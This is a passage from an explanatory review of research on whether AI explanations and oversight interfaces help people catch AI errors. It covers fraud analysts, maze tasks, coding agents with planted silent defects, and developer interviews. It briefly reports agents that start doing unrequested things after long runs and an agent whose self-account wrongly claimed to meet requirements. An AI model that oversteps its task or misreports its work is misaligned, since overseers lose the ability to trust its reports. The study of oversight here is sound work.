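### Professional fraud analysts

Crowd workers judging beer reviews have little at stake and no professional training. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts who used a system from Feedzai, a fraud detection company. The system scores an online retailer's transactions for risk, and analysts decide whether to approve those with middling scores.

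The analysts first reviewed 200 transactions with only the transaction data, then 200 others with the risk score as well. Finally, they reviewed 300 with each of three kinds of explanation. Each explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score. Half of the transactions were fraudulent, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Legitimate transactions rejected | Average time |
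|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

The analysts were most accurate without any help from the model, though they also took longest. When they were given the model's score, their accuracy fell to about chance. Jesus and colleagues count this drop as significant, but only by a lenient standard (p = 0.08). They suggest that the score was little use because the transactions they chose for the study were ones the model was uncertain about.

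Explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement came from rejecting fewer legitimate transactions. Even with the best explanations, the analysts missed more than two thirds of the frauds. The stages always came in the same order, so practice or fatigue could have influenced the results.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, tested the same analysts again under more realistic conditions. The new transactions had the actual fraud rate for such cases, 15%, and analysts could pass doubtful ones to a senior colleague. Each condition had 500 transactions. The researchers included some random or irrelevant explanations to test whether merely having something to read made a difference.

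They also replaced accuracy with a measure of money:

percent dollar regret = revenue lost through wrong decisions / revenue possible with perfect decisions.

Accuracy counts approving a fraudulent order for $20 and one for $1,000 as equally bad. This measure instead weights each mistake by the value of the order and includes longer-term costs, such as losing a customer whose legitimate purchase the analyst rejected.

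Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that explanations helped. They present this as a dramatic change from the first study, but in that study too, the gain over the score alone could have been due to chance. The explanations were not clearly useful even to people with professional experience, though both studies tested only three people, and other analysts might use explanations better.

### Whether an explanation lets people check the answer

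An analyst cannot tell from a list of the features that raised a risk score whether the cardholder placed the order. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that most explanations fail for this reason. In their view, explanations produce complementary performance only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. How well an explanation describes the AI's reasoning hardly matters for a single decision.

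The main example is a maze, where the AI is asked whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit. If the AI only answers "yes", a person has to solve the maze or take the answer on trust. If the AI also draws a path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. Solving a large maze takes a long search, but the time needed to check a drawn path grows only in proportion to its length.

The check can confirm the AI's answer but can't refute it. If the AI's path crosses a wall, the AI has not proved its answer, but the answer may still be right because another path may exist. Small changes to the question can also make the drawing useless. If the maze has three exits and the question is which one is closest, a path to one exit doesn't show how far away the other two are. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help people, but they did not test this.

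Explanations that look similar can differ greatly in how well they help a reader check an answer. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can verify the answer from that sentence alone. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still needs to read the rest, because the reviewer may call the film terrible at the end.

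Suppose an explanation lets people tell every time whether the AI is right, and they solve the question themselves whenever it is wrong. If the AI's accuracy is a and the person's is h, the expected accuracy of the two together is

a + (1 − a)h.

Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that is right only 10% of the time and a person who is right 80% of the time. Together they would be right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of the time. Even a poor AI can therefore help if people can check its answers with little time and effort.

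To support their theory, they sort 29 earlier results. They judge that explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five. All five showed complementary performance, meaning that people with explanations outperformed both the AI alone and unaided people. Of the other 24 results, 21 did not show it. The remaining three did, but people also achieved it with the AI's help but no explanations.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, and they already knew the results. One of their five successes is a trivia study by Feng and Boyd-Graber, which an earlier paper that Fok and Weld co-wrote with Bansal and colleagues lists among the studies without complementary performance. A yes-or-no classification also loses information. The food experiment counts as a failure because people did not outperform the AI, yet the example photographs helped them catch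 more of its mistakes than the ingredient lists did.

The theory helps explain why an explanation can help people detect an AI's errors without helping them predict its answers, or the reverse. A drawn path lets a person check one maze but does not help them predict which mazes the AI will get wrong next. The formula for apartment prices let people work out the model's price but did not show them whether that price was right.

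Knowing which cases an AI tends to get wrong can still help people decide when to rely on it. Fok and Weld mention photographers who switch off automatic exposure in snow because they know it tends to fail there. The photographers can do this before they see the picture, without any explanation from the camera. But most explanations in these experiments were about a single answer, and people had to decide whether to accept that answer.

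### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had already tested people on mazes. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against what they gain from a correct answer, so overreliance is not inevitable. An explanation should then reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task without it.

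Their five studies had 731 participants in total. Each maze was 10, 25 or 50 squares wide and had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested which exit was correct, and it was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its path, which always went through a wall when the AI was wrong. Participants practised with feedback, then solved further mazes without it.

The table gives the estimated reduction in overreliance from each change, measured on the scale of the researchers' statistical model rather than in percentages. An interval entirely above zero is fairly strong evidence of a reduction.

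| Change | Estimated reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a highlighted path, small maze | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Adding a highlighted path, medium maze | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Adding a highlighted path, large maze | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions, medium maze | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions, large maze | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
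| Paying 50 cents instead of 1 cent per correct answer, large maze | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

The highlighted path clearly helped only in the large maze. People could check it in the small maze too, but solving that maze themselves was almost as easy. So to be useful, an explanation has to save people effort as well as let them verify the answer.

Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same path, but people had to trace them through the maze one step at a time. These directions did not reduce overreliance compared with giving no explanation. This fits the food experiment, in which people caught fewer errors with the explanation style that the prediction group found more demanding.

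The benefit of checking an AI's answer depends on how much a correct answer pays and how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a check always reveals a wrong answer and the person then finds the right exit. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, a check earns the person an extra 10 cents on average when a correct answer pays 50 cents, but only a fifth of a cent when it pays 1 cent. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, a check earns just half a cent on average, even at the 50-cent payment. On this account, people will check less as AI systems become more reliable, unless checking takes less effort or errors have worse consequences for the person checking.

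In the fifth study, Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how much people valued an explanation. Participants chose between solving a maze without the explanation for 100 credits and solving it with the explanation for fewer. The researchers adjusted the lower amount after each choice to find how much people would give up. In medium mazes, people gave up about 19 credits more for a highlighted path than for written directions. This difference was worth only about 2 cents, but it supports the idea that people value explanations for the effort they save.

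In an exploratory study, the path turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. This result is less impressive than it looks, because a program can change the colour there only if it has already detected the mistake, and it could then reject the answer without asking anyone.

The mazes were also unusually favourable to explanations, because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real explanations are less perfect and that many tasks have no certain answer. For example, nobody can verify today whether a borrower will repay a loan next year, however easy the explanation is to read.

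### Explanations of a language model's answers

The food and maze experiments used simulated AIs, so better models do not make their results out of date the way they do error rates. People may well still trade effort against accuracy in the same way. But the quality of the explanations could change, since current language models write more fluently than the systems that Bansal and colleagues tested.

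Their study suggests that better explanations alone are not enough to improve accuracy. For the reviews, a researcher chose which phrases to highlight instead of leaving the choice to software. On beer reviews, 53% of people found these explanations useful, compared with 38% for those made by software, but accuracy did not improve significantly. For the logic questions, a researcher wrote a plausible argument for every option, including the wrong ones, which a fluent language model can also do.

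In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) asked 136 people to judge an AI's answers to questions about short texts. Half of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw explanations by ChatGPT, some saw highlighted words in the text, chosen by either people or software, and some saw no explanation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions, but people with no explanation scored higher than those with ChatGPT's explanations.

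People who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with its explanations generally did worse. The method rated lowest for helpfulness and trust had the highest accuracy. The study's design partly explains this, because distrust helps when half of the AI's answers are wrong. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the same distrust would have led people to reject many correct answers.

The result also fits the view that explanations help when they save people effort. People could look up the answer to each question in the text, so an explanation may have saved them little effort. Pafla and colleagues cite a meta-review that found only nine suitable studies among hundreds. That review, too, found that explanations did not significantly improve people's accuracy over the AI's answer alone.

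An explanation can save the reader more effort when the text is longer. Fok and Weld list studies that used multiple-choice questions about long texts. In one study, a fixed written rationale did not produce complementary performance, but in another, an interactive one did. The studies may differ in other ways, so this only suggests that interactivity helps. More simply, the model could quote the passage that supports its answer and give its location. The reader would still have to check the document, because a model can misquote a passage or leave out the sentence that contradicts it.

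## Catching errors in the work of coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that can use software tools. It can plan a change to a program, edit the files, run the code and fix its own mistakes before the user looks at anything, which leaves the user much more to check than a single answer to a question. Often the user sees only the finished program and a short summary.

An agent's work is hard to predict because it involves many steps. Suppose someone predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and their mistakes at different steps are independent. They would predict every step of a 20-step task only 36% of the time. They don't need to predict every step, since many routes lead to a working program, but they do need some idea of where the agent may have gone wrong. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes a "goal-plan-execution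 gap". An agent can misread the goal, plan badly, or carry out a good plan badly.

Unlike most users, programmers can run what the AI system produces. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) suggests that a narrow coding agent with tests and a record of its changes may be easier to verify than a stronger general agent that operates an account through the screen. Coding should therefore be a favourable case for oversight.

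### An experiment with silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each. Six participants rated themselves as beginners, 23 as intermediate and seven as advanced. In each task, a coding agent wrote one function. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Before submitting the code, they had to make it pass automatic checks. The researchers told them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

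In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, the code was wrong but passed the checks, which the researchers call a silent defect. Each participant did one task of each kind, learned how their solutions had done, and then did three new tasks with the kinds in the same order.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. The rate depended heavily on the defect:

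| Task | Silent defect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Drops members who attend more than one class | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps a member's first-listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 |
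| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different in the final sort | 6 of 12 |
| Add up members' charges | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 |

### What a user had to expect

The function for class times should merge two classes in the same room if the second starts before the first ends, so the condition should be `next_start < current_end`. The agent wrote `<=` instead.

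Suppose the first class runs from 9:00 to 10:00. Both versions of the code correctly merge the two classes if the second starts at 9:30, and correctly keep them separate if it starts at 11:00. The results differ only if the second class starts at exactly 10:00, when the correct code returns two classes and the agent's code returns one long one. A user who tested one overlap and one gap would see two correct results and might reasonably stop there. To find the defect by testing, the user would have to think of trying back-to-back classes and know that these should stay separate.

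The refund defect was easier to find. If a member has an approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50, the total should be zero, but the agent's code returns $50. A test with a cancelled charge would not reveal this, because the code handles cancellations correctly. Most people found the defect anyway, probably because refunds were part of the task and people know how a refund should affect a bill.

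To catch either defect, participants had to choose an input that would expose it and know the correct output for that input. They did not have to predict that the agent would make that mistake. Knowing the agent could have helped them choose the input, since a programmer who has seen an agent make errors on boundary cases will test those cases. But Dissanayake and colleagues planted the defects themselves, so experience with real agents may not have helped participants find them. The researchers also never asked participants to predict what the agent would write, so the study measures error detection and bears on simulatability only indirectly.

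Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, while people who had used AI agents more did not do detectably better. This hints that the ability to judge code mattered more than a mental model of agents, which would come from experience with them. But Python skill and agent experience were both self-reported, and the beginner and advanced groups were tiny.

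### Checks that could not reveal the defect

Most participants did not simply accept the agent's work. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond running the required checks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got, and the 43 failures break down as follows:

| Where the attempt failed | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made only generic checks | 23 |
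| Tested a plausible but unrelated risk | 5 |
| Exposed the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Generic checks included rerunning the supplied example and asking the agent to "check" its own code. One participant ran the test cases and the required checks and, when both passed, assumed the solution was correct. Another noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether capital letters mattered, tested that, and saw the code fail.

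So in 29 of the 43 failures, people never examined a risk specific to the task, which shows that having time and permission to check is not enough. Prediction could plausibly help here, because someone who knows where an agent tends to go wrong has a reason to try one input before another, just as Marvin's users learned to press the button for small circles. The experiment doesn't show how much this would help, because nobody received such information.

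The five people who exposed a defect without recognising it already had the wrong output in front of them, so a better mental model of the agent would not obviously have helped them.

### Confidence, time and earlier failures

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they chose 4 or 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so a supervisor who rechecks code only when feeling unsure would often not recheck defective code.

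People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The ratings averaged 4.14 for defects that people caught and 3.49 for those they missed. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher for the one they caught. The ratings were less useful for comparing one person with another.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not. Anyone who finds a defect also has to correct it and test the correction, so the difference doesn't show that another five minutes of checking would have saved the failed attempts. The refund task had the highest success rate and the shortest average time, 6.1 minutes, while people spent 8.7 minutes on the class-times task and almost all of them missed the defect.

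The order of the tasks may also have mattered. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when there was a correct task in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people alert but a single success is enough to relax them again.

I would not put much weight on this. The 11 tasks came from six people, and the two groups' tasks were not all the same, although the difference remained after an adjustment for difficulty. When the silent defect came before the visible failure in a round, participants caught it 39% of the time. If alertness had just worn off, detection should have returned to about that level, but it fell to 9%. A success right after a failure might make people more trusting than they were at the start, but chance is at least as good an explanation. The published totals also imply one more catch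 among these 35 tasks than the two counts add up to, and in a group of 11, one catch changes the rate by nine points.

More data support the change between rounds. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing which of their solutions had failed. They did not check more often, and their confidence hardly changed, but more of their checks addressed the right risk. One participant said the results "made me think that there might be a trap" in the tasks. Everyone saw their results, so the improvement could also come from practice.

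### Showing people the agent's steps

Users who miss errors in the finished work might catch them if they can see how the agent produced it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of showing this. The agent in the study, Magentic-UI, browses the web instead of writing programs, but its users also have to review a long series of actions. Its standard display is a trace, which lists the agent's plan, actions and screenshots in order.

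The researchers ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, people used the standard display for several tasks, including working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent could not find the child price and estimated it, and only three of those users noticed.

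In the second study, people judged finished answers using one of three shorter displays. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in sequence. The citation display gave a written justification with links to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, marked which ones the agent had met, and stated the assumptions it had made, for example that the family would bring no guests.

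| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right answers judged correctly | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time on wrong answers | 427 s | 294 s | 542 s |

Each display had its own three questions, so the questions may account for some or all of the difference. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart lets a person judge whether the plan makes sense, but it can hide mistakes the agent made in carrying out the steps.

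For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace and linked each requirement to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the plain trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Plain trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| All answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people recognised an error | 271 s | 230 s |
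| Average confidence when people missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Judging by the averages, people recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new interface only because they accepted two more right answers. They also found errors faster with it, but with so few participants the true effect on time could be zero. The evidence that they were more confident with it when they missed an error is only slightly stronger.

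The researchers wrote the checklists by hand and based them on the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement got a green tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence. Hong and Roth's students also gained far more confidence than accuracy from GPT-4's explanations.

Several participants also wanted to know what the agent had not done, such as which sources it had not opened. One said they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete. The trace could not help much with this because it recorded only what the agent did.

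### What developers check in practice

Outside the laboratory, oversight often starts before the agent does anything. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents for work at least weekly. The interviews took place in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked for the same company as the researchers, so their habits may not be typical.

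Developers first set limits, for example by listing files the agent must never delete. Many then asked the agent for a plan, and questioned and revised the plan before letting the agent write code. They also split large jobs into small ones, so that the agent had fewer decisions to make and each result was easier to test. One developer learned to do this after an agent made an important technical decision in one part of a project, then forgot it hours later and decided differently elsewhere.

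A good mental model of the agent seems to help developers instruct it. One developer described a growing sense of what the agent gets wrong and what it gets right almost every time, and used that sense to decide how much guidance to give. This is some evidence that people find prediction useful with real agents. But the developer used it to prevent errors by giving better instructions, and the interviews don't show whether it helped with finding errors in finished code.

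A plan also makes an agent easier to predict, as long as the agent follows it. The developer knows roughly what should happen and can treat any departure from the plan as a warning. But a plan is usually too general to reveal small mistakes. "Merge classes that overlap" is a good plan, but the agent in the silent-defect experiment could have followed it and still written <= instead of <.

The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this is because the jobs were small and quick. Some developers relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. One had noticed that agents start doing things nobody asked for after 30 minutes to an hour. Another found that further messages could not get an agent back on course, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

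Developers reviewed the finished code more closely when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing is slow because the developer did not write the code, and because each correction by the agent can change other parts and require another review.

To save time, the developers used shortcuts:

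- They treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they did not know. One released a feature in a programming language he or she had not known a month before.

The silent-defect experiment shows the danger of relying on passing tests, since all 71 defects had passed. The tests were deliberately weak, however, and several developers said that this shortcut is only as good as the tests. One proposed that people should take full responsibility for the test cases and ignore the code, but whoever wrote the tests would still have to think of cases such as back-to-back classes.

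### Whether reviewing the finished work is enough

Passi and Singh argue that checking an agent's final results is not enough to catch its errors. Their best example comes from a computational biology laboratory, where researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average speed for each fly and then averaged across the flies. Instead it used a single fly to represent the group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the results fell within the accepted range. The researchers discovered the mistake only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

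A user who accepted that result would have had the right number, but the same method could give a badly wrong one with other flies. The method therefore matters to someone who plans to use the agent again, even when the output is correct.

Passi and Singh conclude that a chance to intervene is of little use unless people understand the system, can see what it is doing and can control its behaviour. A stop button like the one Article 14 mentions does not help users who cannot tell when to press it.

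*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people have to supervise agents as they work, because reviewing outputs does not reliably catch agents' errors and nobody can test every possible sequence of actions in advance. But agents produce more information than people can follow, and constant requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. The paper also argues that people who delegate a task get less practice at it and become worse at judging the results.

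The experiments partly support this. People who reviewed finished code missed most silent defects, and were confident when they did. But a suitable test or a careful reading would have revealed every defect, and when people produced evidence that revealed one, they fixed it in 26 of 35 cases. The main weakness was their choice of what to test, so better test cases might help more than live supervision.

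Seeing more of the process may not solve the problem either. Magentic-UI's users had the whole trace and still missed almost half of the wrong answers. Traces can also be too long to read. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Reading those messages at 240 words a minute takes half an hour.

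One recommendation is to show a few telling signs instead of everything. In one laboratory task, an agent had to work out when a walking fly's leg was on the ground. A researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so something had gone wrong if the two lines didn't alternate. He could make this check using his knowledge of flies, without knowing about the agent.

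The plot would not reveal every error, though. Some programming languages number the first item in a list 0 and others 1. If an agent moves data between them without correcting for this, every label shifts by one video frame, and the plot still looks plausible. A person has to know that this mistake is likely in order to look for it. Knowing the subject and knowing the system's typical failures each help a person catch errors that the other would miss.

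The claim that overseers lose their skills over time has less support here. The silent-defect experiment tested each person in a single session, and frequent users of agents did no worse than others. In interviews before the experiment, one person said their coding skills were "getting rusty". Mitchell and colleagues draw mainly on research about other kinds of automation and AI use. To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, they reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. The improvement between the two rounds is modest evidence that people do adapt, at least when they learn what they missed. Passi also co-wrote the developer interview study and both critiques, so the agreement between these sources is not independent confirmation.

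Some of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose fit the evidence better than their general thesis does. One is to have users record their own view before they see the agent's, much as people in the third apartment price experiment did. Another is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether reviewers catch them. Dissanayake and colleagues did essentially this, and their participants caught more errors after seeing their own results. An organisation that tried this would have to remove the planted errors before releasing the work, and its reviewers might get better at finding only the kinds of errors that were planted.

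Planted errors could also help test the claim about approval fatigue. Neither Mitchell and colleagues nor Dhanorkar and colleagues report how often users approve, refuse or interrupt an agent's actions, and such figures would be hard to interpret without knowing how many of the approved actions were wrong. Suppose users approve 98 of 100 requests. If two requests were harmful and users refused both, they caught every harmful request. If ten were harmful, users approved at least eight of them.
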